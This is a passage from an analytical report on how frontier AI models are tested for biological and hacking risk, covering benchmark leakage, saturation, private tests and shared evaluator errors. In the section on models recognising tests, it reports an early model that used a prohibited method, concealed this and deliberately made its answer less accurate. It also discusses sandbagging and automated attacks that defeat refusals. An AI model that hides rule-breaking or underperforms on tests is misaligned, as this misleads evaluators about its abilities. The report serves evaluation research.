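Here each *B* is a model's score on a benchmark, and each *β* is the weight that best fits past trials. A developer could calculate a new model's expected uplift from its benchmark scores and reserve human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. But estimating several weights requires more trials than anyone has published. The forecast would also leave out any capability that the benchmarks don't measure. If a new model were much better at coaching a nervous beginner and none of the benchmarks measured that, the predicted uplift would stay the same.

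Long operations and groups of agents are expensive to test for other reasons. A realistic test of whether a model could stay hidden in a company's network for a month would need a working network, people to defend it and a month for every attempt. For groups of agents, the number of possible combinations grows quickly as models are added. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each group may behave differently from its individual members. Researchers have made these tests affordable by keeping the settings small, and all nine multi-agent benchmarks in the survey by Li, Fung and colleagues use sandboxes and limited tools.

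### Biology as a test case

Developers' tests overlap most in biology, so it is a good subject for comparing what the shared suites measure with what an attacker would have to do. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, examined how eight companies were testing for biological risk in mid-2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The table divides the work of making a biological weapon into broad parts and compares the shared suites with other kinds of test.

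| Part of the work | What the shared suites test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a pathogen and making a plan | Background knowledge (WMDP) | Planning trials by several companies |
| Getting materials, equipment and a laboratory | Almost nothing | Anthropic's test of evading DNA screening |
| Solving problems with experiments | Troubleshooting questions (Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA) | Laboratory trials with novices |
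| Doing the laboratory work by hand | Nothing | Laboratory trials with novices |
| Preparing and releasing the weapon | Questions on past weapons programmes (WMDP) | Expert review of written attack plans |

People who doubt that chatbots could enable a biological attack usually point to parts of the work that the suites barely test. One is somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people gain by doing experiments and find hard to put into words. A model cannot give a beginner this skill, even if it answers every troubleshooting question correctly. These skeptics also argue that making a virus takes an expensive, well-equipped laboratory, which is hard to assemble without attracting attention. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model would help someone do this.

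Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but think neither rules out the danger. Virologists do not seem to regard manual skills as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. In a newer essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. If they are right, the missing test of manual skill matters less than it seems, and high scores on the knowledge tests should cause more concern.

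The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues offers some evidence for both sides. Few people in either group completed the core sequence of tasks, but those with models tended to get further. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A benchmark that tests a model on its own cannot show whether a beginner would find a video more useful than a model with an expert-level score.

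Ho and Berg expected even laboratory trials to leave a good deal of doubt. A trial can overestimate the danger if, like Hong and colleagues' trial, it gives participants a laboratory that an attacker would have to find. It can also underestimate the danger, because a determined attacker could keep trying for much longer than eight weeks.

Ho and Berg conclude that the evaluations of mid-2025 neither provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons nor ruled it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They also note that these evaluations concern language models. Specialised systems for designing proteins or other biological molecules might do more to increase the harm from the worst attacks, and a test of troubleshooting advice would not detect that.

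### How far red-teaming and private tests fill the gaps

One objection to these audits is that developers do not rely on public suites alone. Prandi and colleagues concede that companies commission confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Vanschoren calls red-teaming by human experts indispensable. The Amazon study, for example, was a private evaluation that covered subjects missing from the shared suites.

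Several of OpenAI's recent biology tests have no close equivalent among the five suites. Turner (2026) quotes the company's descriptions of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have learned the answers from published papers. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately. In a third test, from Sequitur Research, the model plans and carries out simulated laboratory work to change the DNA of three harmless organisms.

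These examples show that private tests cover subjects that public ones don't, but outsiders usually cannot tell how good the private tests are. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's 2025 trial of AI help with acquiring biological weapons. The company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which is impossible to reach if the scale stops at 100%. The scale may well have gone higher, but Anthropic did not say so in the system card, and it did not publish the marking scheme. Some secrecy is reasonable when a test could help an attacker, but Anthropic could have safely revealed the range of possible scores.

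Red teams rarely compare people who have the model with people who don't. Gupta and colleagues describe an exception, an earlier RAND experiment that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups, but it used models from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

A private test also usually covers only one company's models. Ho and Berg note that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model would do on another company's private tests. The public evidence therefore supports the reply fairly well for biology and hacking at the largest American developers, but only patchily for radiological weapons, manipulation and groups of agents. For example, the five main suites contain no questions about radiological attacks, and DeepSeek has published no results on whether its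 V4 model could help with one.

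## How public suites leak, saturate and get replaced

Many public suites stop being useful for distinguishing the best models within a few years. Tasks and answers spread across the internet and into training data, so a model can score well by remembering them. Models also improve until the best all score close to the maximum. An evaluator can't tell from a score of 95% alone whether a model remembered the answers or has become good at the tasks.

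### How answers reach the models

The NYU CTF Dataset, a collection of exercises from a student-run contest, provides a clear example of contamination in hacking tests. Zhang and colleagues report that when the dataset's creators tested Anthropic's Claude 3, it beat the median human score in the contest's 2022 finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended. The 2023 exercises may have been somewhat harder, but such a large drop suggests that Claude 3 was trained on solutions to the earlier ones.

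Cybench was partly protected from leakage at first because many of its tasks were recent. Nearly half came out after December 2023, and of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had training data from after that month. Nearly all the other models' successful runs were on tasks released after their training data ended. But this protection expires as new models are trained on later data. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the end of Claude Mythos 5.1's training data, almost two years after Zhang and colleagues put Cybench's tasks online with a working solution to each.

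Benchmark writers often put a canary string, a long random code, into every file. Model developers can then search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers run the search and every copy keeps the code. If a 2024 benchmark reuses a contest exercise, a 2023 blog post explaining the solution won't contain the benchmark's canary. Developers can also delete text that matches the questions word for word, but this misses translations and paraphrases.

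Answers can also reach a model during the test if it can search the web. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, it used more than two dozen URL patterns to block pages. The patterns covered whole sites, such as Hugging Face, as well as individual papers, a comment thread and a document uploaded to Scribd. Anthropic could only block the leaks it knew about, and new ones will appear as people keep discussing the questions.

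Hacking suites built on real software flaws have a subtler problem. Once a company fixes a flaw, the fix becomes public, often with an account of how to exploit the flaw. *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a new hacking test from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for developers and governments, calls this "known-solution contamination". A model that succeeds on such a task may have worked out the attack, adapted one it had read about, or remembered it. A model that remembers published flaws is still useful to attackers, who often use them against organisations that haven't installed the fix. But its score is weak evidence that it could find a flaw nobody knows about.

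### Training for the test and recognising it

A developer can raise a model's score without showing it any answers, by training it on tasks similar to the benchmark's. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, through extra training and human expertise. Slater sells another way of testing security, so he has some reason to belittle the benchmarks. Still, four weeks is much less time than experts usually need to write a good suite. Such training may also make a model better at real hacking, but the score doesn't show how much of the increase comes from that improvement.

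Models can also recognise when they are being tested. A public suite makes this easier because its instructions and published transcripts may be in the training data. Analyses of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. In experiments with LAB-Bench's biology questions and other tests, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested.

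Recognition matters most if a model has a reason to do badly, such as expecting that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Anthropic's monitoring found no such deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. In a related case, Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited. Instead of disclosing this, the model worked on the question anyway and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. Anthropic saw attempts to conceal rule-breaking in fewer than 0.001% of interactions with early versions and found no clear case in the final version. Still, a contamination check that looks for suspiciously exact answers would miss a model that behaved this way.

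### WMDP as a training target

Most developers want their models to score high on benchmarks, but researchers also train models to score low on WMDP, as its creators intended. Li and colleagues released the suite with an unlearning method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), and used the suite to show that the method worked.

CUT alters a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. For a keyword such as "bioterrorism", the researchers give the original model one sentence that calls it a novice in the subject and another that calls it an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives a direction, *h*, that points from expert to novice. They then retrain the model to minimise

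$$\text{loss} = \lVert M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here *M* is the activations of the model being trained and *M*₀ is those of the original model. The first term pushes the model's response to hazardous text (*x*_f) towards a novice's, by an amount set by *c*. The second term keeps its response to harmless Wikipedia text (*x*_r) as it was, and *α* sets the weight of this term.

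Li and colleagues did not train on WMDP's questions, but they took the hazardous biology text from papers that the question writers had used, so the training closely targeted what the test measured. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
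| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Both models ended up scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing, and their general knowledge fell only slightly. But the MMLU average doesn't reflect how much Zephyr-7B lost of its knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security, which doctors and network defenders would need.

Li and colleagues also tried to recover the hazardous knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the models' activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. They then ran an automated attack that searches for text strings to make a model comply. It overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This result is encouraging, but they tested the attack on only one question from each of the two subjects.

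Other researchers later tried harder to recover knowledge supposedly deleted by this kind of unlearning and by other methods, and they got much of it back. Often they only had to retrain the model briefly on a small amount of text, some of it unrelated to weapons. The methods seem to have blocked access to the knowledge more than they removed it.

A low WMDP score is therefore reassuring mainly when nobody has trained the model to get one. After unlearning, the score shows that the model no longer answers these questions, but retraining may restore the answers. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can retrain them. To find out whether the knowledge is gone, an evaluator should try to restore it and then run WMDP again.

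WMDP is now more useful for studying unlearning than for comparing leading models. GPT-4 already answered most of the biology questions correctly in 2024, and several later open models score about the same. By September 2026, xAI was the only large developer still reporting WMDP results.

### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

When Zhang and colleagues released Cybench in August 2024, they intended it to remain relevant "for years to come". The best model at the time solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. Eighteen months later, Anthropic called the suite saturated. The table shows the average single-attempt success rates that Anthropic reported in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

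| Model | February 2026 card (37 tasks) | April 2026 card (35 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not reported | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not reported | 100% |

Anthropic left out three of the 40 tasks in the first card, because of limits on its computing set-up and time, and five in the second, because of the set-up alone. The scores of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 rose between the two cards, although the models had not changed, because Anthropic corrected software that had marked some correct submissions as wrong. Dropping two more tasks may also have helped. Opus 4.5 gained ten points, almost as much as the gap between it and Opus 4.6. As models approach full marks, mistakes in the test make up a growing share of their remaining failures.

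Even a perfect score on 35 tasks leaves some doubt. If Cybench's tasks were a random sample of similar exercises, a model that failed one in 12 such exercises would still have a (11/12)³⁵ chance, or about 5%, of solving all 35. Mythos Preview's result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8% on similar exercises, and it provides even less information about harder ones. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and began to rely more on tests with real software.

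Saturated tests confused a public argument about Mythos Preview that spring. Some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated its abilities, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that many of those benchmarks were close to saturated, and that some of the scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. When Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, the released version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The older tests could not show this difference because both models scored near the top.

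### What predicts saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this problem is across 60 text benchmarks. Their index compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best model's, *s*₅, and asks whether the gap is larger than the uncertainty in the scores:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

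The index is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. The usual formula for the uncertainty divides by *n*, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n* so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

This choice makes a big difference. For a benchmark with 1,600 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, using the square root gives an *R* of 0.55 and an *S* of 0.74, which counts as high saturation. Using *n* itself gives an *R* of 3.5 and an *S* of almost zero, so the same benchmark counts as hardly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change to all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five, though the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. Their headline result, that 29 of the 60 show high or very high saturation,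 is therefore less certain than the ranking.

They found that older benchmarks and smaller ones tend to be more saturated. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more questions reduce uncertainty, which lowers *S*. Size still matters in practice, because a suite with 40 tasks can't distinguish two models whose scores differ by a few points.

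Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample contained only four of them, too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. UK AISI's experience suggests that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in the institute's own set that would take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. UK AISI keeps the set useful by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are too high to estimate how long a task the best models can handle. The limit lets UK AISI compare new models with old ones, but the scores understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

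### Worn-out tests of AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both used SWE-bench Verified in testing for AI research ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) recounts. Akhtar and colleagues summarise OpenAI's reasons, which were that many of the problems models often failed had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant software a model had seen in training.

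Leaked solutions make a model look more capable than it is, while faulty checks make it look less capable. Understating capability is the worse error in a safety test because it can falsely reassure people. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified and set its threshold for concern at half of them, or 22.5. The model solved 21.24 on average, about the same as Opus 4.5. If the checks for some of these problems rejected correct solutions, this apparent plateau just below the threshold may have come from the faulty checks rather than from a limit on the models' abilities.

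RE-Bench has saturated less completely. Opus 4.6 passed nearly all its runs on METR's pass-or-fail version, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. But the original scores have no fixed maximum, so they can still distinguish between models that would all pass.

Anthropic's private equivalent also saturated. One task was to speed up the training of a small language model. The threshold was a fourfold speed-up, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold one. It passed the thresholds on most of the other tasks too. Anthropic said it would discontinue the suite because the results could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability.

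Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with Mythos Preview to judge that the model could not replace its researchers. It held this judgement with "less confidence than for any prior model" and conceded that the basis for it was hard to make clear to others. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was still "going on vibes" when it assessed that later model. The complaint undervalues months of daily use by experts a little, but outsiders can't repeat that use the way they could rerun a benchmark.

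### The next generation of hacking tests

In CyberGym, a model must crash a program by exploiting a past flaw described in its instructions. An attempt counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version. Mythos Preview scored 83% in April 2026, against 67% for Opus 4.6, so there still seemed to be some room for improvement. By June, Epoch AI suspected that the suite was essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague, and the instructions don't make clear that the model must use only the flaw described. Leading models can crash the program through some flaw at least 95% of the time, so in many of their apparent failures they had crashed it through a different flaw.

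ExploitBench tests whether a model can do more than cause a crash. Each of its 41 tasks has a ladder of 16 capabilities, the last of which is running arbitrary code inside the browser's sandbox. For its Claude results, Anthropic gave each model up to 300 turns and three attempts under each of two sets of prompts, then sent the transcripts to the suite's authors, who verified the results. According to a Chinese-language summary, jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), Mythos Preview had reached the top of the ladder on 21 tasks as of May, and the next-best model on two. By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

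ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws in the V8 browser engine, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Within a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Mythos Preview also captured another 69 flags in ways that didn't count, so its official score understates how dangerous it was. The maximum possible score is well below 100%, because ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to take full control. If the maximum is 65% and OpenAI counted all 898 flaws, Astra's score of 42.4% is about two-thirds of what is possible.

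UK AISI's cyber ranges test whole attacks instead of single flaws. A model starts inside a simulated network and has to carry out a chain of steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes one range with 32 steps on a company network, which would take an expert about 14 hours, and another with seven steps on an industrial control system. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company range and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A few months later, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company range in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

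The ranges have no active defenders, so a model can finish them without having to hide. UK AISI plans to add defences, which would begin to test whether a model could stay undetected in a company's network.

FrontierCyber, which Irregular released in June 2026, goes further by using real phones, databases and other systems with their normal protections. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. In one task, the model controls an app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the phone's Downloads folder. A hidden code proves success, and other markers reveal partial progress. For example, Irregular may install an app with an unusual name. If a model that should have access only to the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past one of the phone's protections.

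Such realism makes scores harder to compare over time, because real systems receive updates. Irregular says that June and September results are not comparable even on identical software, because a flaw that a model discovers in June may be public knowledge by September. It therefore compares only models that it tests at the same time on the same version of the suite.

Watching models find flaws in everyday use can't replace a controlled test. After 21 organisations got access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities they recorded rose to 262% above its 2025 average in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may partly reflect people searching more.

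Harder tests may not last long either. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a suite's hardest tasks were eight times as long as models could manage, models would catch up after three doublings, or about 14 months. Writing and checking the suite could take up a good part of that time.

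### Shared suites and private tasks

As older hacking tests become less useful, developers are converging on new public suites and building more private ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and the British and American institutes all reported ExploitBench results within months of its release. But several tests in Epoch AI's comparison each belong to a single organisation, including UK AISI's exercises and ranges, OpenAI's 15 simulated networks and a set of web tests from the security company XBOW. Epoch AI had to read some of those scores off published charts.

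CyScenarioBench, another test from Irregular, falls between the two. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported results on it. In June 2026 Epoch AI wrote that Irregular had confirmed that the numbers were comparable between companies. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November, lists 76.3% for its own model and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, with a note that each lab's scores come from "unique tasks". Both statements could be right if Irregular gives each company different tasks of equal difficulty, or if it changed the arrangement after June. Separate tasks make it harder for one developer's leak to spoil another's test, but readers have to trust Irregular that the tasks are equally hard.

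A private replacement can also be narrower than it looks. Anthropic built a test from flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, with 50 groups of crashes as starting points. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, wherever it had started, so Anthropic ran a second version without them. Mythos Preview still did best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before, apparently because it no longer spent time on those flaws, which looked promising but which it couldn't exploit.

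The new public suites also share a gap in testing whether models can find flaws. CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all give the model a description of a flaw and test whether it can exploit it. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. FrontierCyber now tests discovery, but it depends on racks of physical devices that a small institute couldn't easily copy. A team that moves from Cybench to ExploitBench therefore gets a harder test of exploitation but still learns little about whether a model can find new flaws.

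### What a saturated suite is still good for

A saturated suite can still show that a model has an ability. If a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can solve professional hacking exercises, a score of 95% on Cybench is enough to act on, provided the model hadn't memorized the answers. The company needs a harder test only to find out how far the model is beyond the threshold.

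Old suites can also help developers notice that something has broken. If one version of a model scores 100% on Cybench and the next scores 60%, the developer should check for a faulty tool, a refusal or deliberate underperformance before concluding that the model has become worse at hacking. A small drop is much weaker evidence of a problem. Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Opus 4.7 scored 96%, a difference of between one and two tasks out of 35.

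Saturated suites are most useful for testing smaller models and those with downloadable weights, because the newest tests can be too hard for them. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, so that test couldn't show which was better at hacking. Cybench's tasks range from very easy to very hard, so it can still distinguish between models well below the leading ones. The main risk is contamination, since a small model released in 2026 may have trained on two years of published Cybench solutions. If such a model scores surprisingly well, an evaluator can give it a few recent contest exercises of similar difficulty and check whether it does as well.

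## Shared errors and the mix of common and independent tests

When a worn-out suite is retired, evaluators may all move to the same replacement and remain as dependent on one another as before. Suppose four organisations run the new suite on a model and none finds a dangerous level of hacking ability. Their agreement is less reassuring if all four could have missed the danger for the same reason.

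### A common-cause model

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. Two pressure sensors protect a plant better than one, but not if a technician miscalibrates both or a single blocked pipe cuts both off. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* defines a common cause event as one in which a shared cause directly makes two or more components faulty at about the same time.

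The simplest way to quantify such events is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failures into independent failures and those in which every other component fails too. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries.

The same calculation works for evaluators. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, each of *n* evaluators misses it with probability *p*, and a share *b* of those misses has a common cause that affects everyone. Then

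$$P(\text{all miss}) \approx bp + \big((1-b)\,p\big)^n$$

The first term is the chance of a shared miss, and the second is the chance that all the evaluators miss the same danger separately. With four evaluators who each miss one danger in five, *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 4. If their misses never share a cause, the chance that all four miss a danger is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. If half of their misses have a common cause, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)⁴, or about 0.10, more than 60 times as high.

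Suppose that before any testing the odds were even that the model was dangerous, and that the tests never raise false alarms. One evaluator's clean result is five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, so it lowers the odds of danger to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. Four independent clean results lower the odds by a factor of 625, to a probability of 0.16%. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a cause that affects all four, the four results lower the odds only by a factor of ten, to a probability of 9%.

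| Share of misses with a common cause (*b*) | Chance that all four miss | Four clean results cut the odds of danger by | Equivalent number of independent results |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 625 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 48 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.051 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 5 | 1 |

Even a small common cause makes multiple results much less informative. At *b* = 0.1, four results are worth fewer than two and a half independent ones. Adding evaluators doesn't help much, because the chance that all of them miss can never fall below *bp*. At *b* = 0.5, that chance is 0.11 with two evaluators, 0.1001 with four, and 0.1 with a hundred.

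For industrial hardware, *b* is usually low. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in an international safety standard that gives 1% to 10% for sensors and valves, and an older checklist that gives about 30% when every factor gets the worst rating. *b* should be much higher for evaluators who run the same suite, because all of them will miss any ability the suite doesn't test, even though their software and elicitation effort can differ.

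### What the formula leaves out

In the beta-factor model, every common cause affects all evaluators. But a bug in one harness affects only the evaluators who use it, so the formula overstates the harm of partial sharing.

Multiplying the evaluators' average miss rates underestimates the chance that they all miss a danger when some dangers are harder to find than others. Suppose four evaluators work separately, and each has a 39% chance of missing a danger in the harder half and a 1% chance of missing one in the easier half. Each misses 20% on average, but the chance that all four miss is (0.39⁴ + 0.01⁴)/2, or about 0.012. That is about seven times the 0.0016 expected if all dangers were equally hard to find. The evaluators therefore tend to fail together even though they share no tasks or software.

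Nobody knows *b* for AI evaluations. A plant operator can count how often two pumps failed together, but no one has a list of the dangers that every evaluator missed. Researchers could estimate *b* by giving a model a known problem and seeing which evaluators find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could not examine the model's weights or training data, did not. Measuring how often teams fail together would take many such exercises, with many kinds of problem.

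The formula also covers only the evaluators, not the model they all test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide gives the example of an emergency water system with two separate branches that draw from a single intake line. If the valve in that line fails, the system fails however reliable the branches are. Similarly, a model that deliberately underperformed whenever it recognised a test could defeat four quite different suites at once.

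### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having several teams write the same program separately. The system would run all the versions and use the majority result, on the assumption that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

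Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million simulated cases and compared the answers with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

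Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. That is about ten times the 126 or so shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had corrected with the help of an earlier experiment. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the students named mostly the same parts as the most difficult.

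Supporters of the method objected that better development practices would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a later NASA study of 20 programs, written using different methods, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. They added that different faults can cause programs to fail on the same input. Some of the programs that failed together had mistakes in apparently unrelated places.

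The reply also supports separate development. On average, a single program in the 1986 experiment failed 0.07% of the time, while a vote among three failed 0.004% of the time. That rate is about 18 times lower, although full independence would have reduced it to about 0.0001%. Separate development still gave far more protection than running one program three times.

AI evaluators have some advantages over these programmers. The students all had to solve the same problem, whereas an evaluator can choose which danger to test for. It also takes only one evaluator to find a danger, while a majority of the programs had to be right. No input made all 27 programs fail, so if one correct program had been enough, the group would have caught every failure in the million cases. But Knight and Leveson could recognise failures only because they had a trusted program for comparison, and they acknowledged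 that they would have missed a mistake shared by that program and the other 27. Evaluators have no such trusted answer to compare against when they test what a new model can do.

Experiments of this kind also have limits. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. AI evaluators do not need such extreme reliability, but they have far fewer cases to learn from.

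### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organisations relying on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed firms that hire from one pool of candidates and rank them with either a shared algorithm or their own staff. They showed that the firms can hire worse employees overall if all of them use the algorithm, even when it is more accurate than any one firm's staff.

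This happens because a second opinion adds new information. After the first firm hires the algorithm's top-ranked candidate, a second firm using the same ranking hires the next candidate on the list, even if the ranking is wrong. A firm that did its own interviews might have noticed that the third candidate was better.

The hiring model fits AI testing only loosely. A firm that hires a candidate takes that person away from other firms, whereas an evaluator who finds a danger can tell everyone. Evaluators therefore lose less by using the same test than firms do by using the same ranking. In both cases, though, a more accurate tool can be the best choice for each user and still leave the group knowing less.

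Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied a closer parallel in *Picking on the Same Person?*, which asks whether shared components lead to the same people being rejected everywhere. They compared how often every system fails a person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all systems fail})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \dots \times P(\text{system } n \text{ fails})}$$

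An *H* of 1 means that failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. In the example of four evaluators who share half of their misses, *H* is 0.1001/0.0016, or about 63.

Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, but the results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed. This is a reason to measure whether a particular shared component causes shared failures before assuming that it does. The systems they studied made decisions about individual people, who could be counted, but an evaluator looking for dangers can't calculate *H* without knowing which dangers were there to find.

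### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how mistakes in one popular benchmark can reach everyone who runs it. It contains 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 launch announcements came after that report.

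The 60% figure shows that developers did not abandon the benchmark, but it is weak evidence that they ignored the criticism. The benchmark came out in January 2025, so about half of the mentions would have come after July even at a steady rate. Some developers might have mentioned it more often if the report had not been published.

The way the organisers selected questions probably increased the share with wrong answers in the key. They accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, if nearly all of them did. Suppose that contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and that models get 85% of the sound questions right. The filter then removes all but about 143 of the sound questions but keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers those correctly doesn't match the key. The error rate therefore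 rises from 5% to 26%. Later expert review should catch some of these mistakes, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full.

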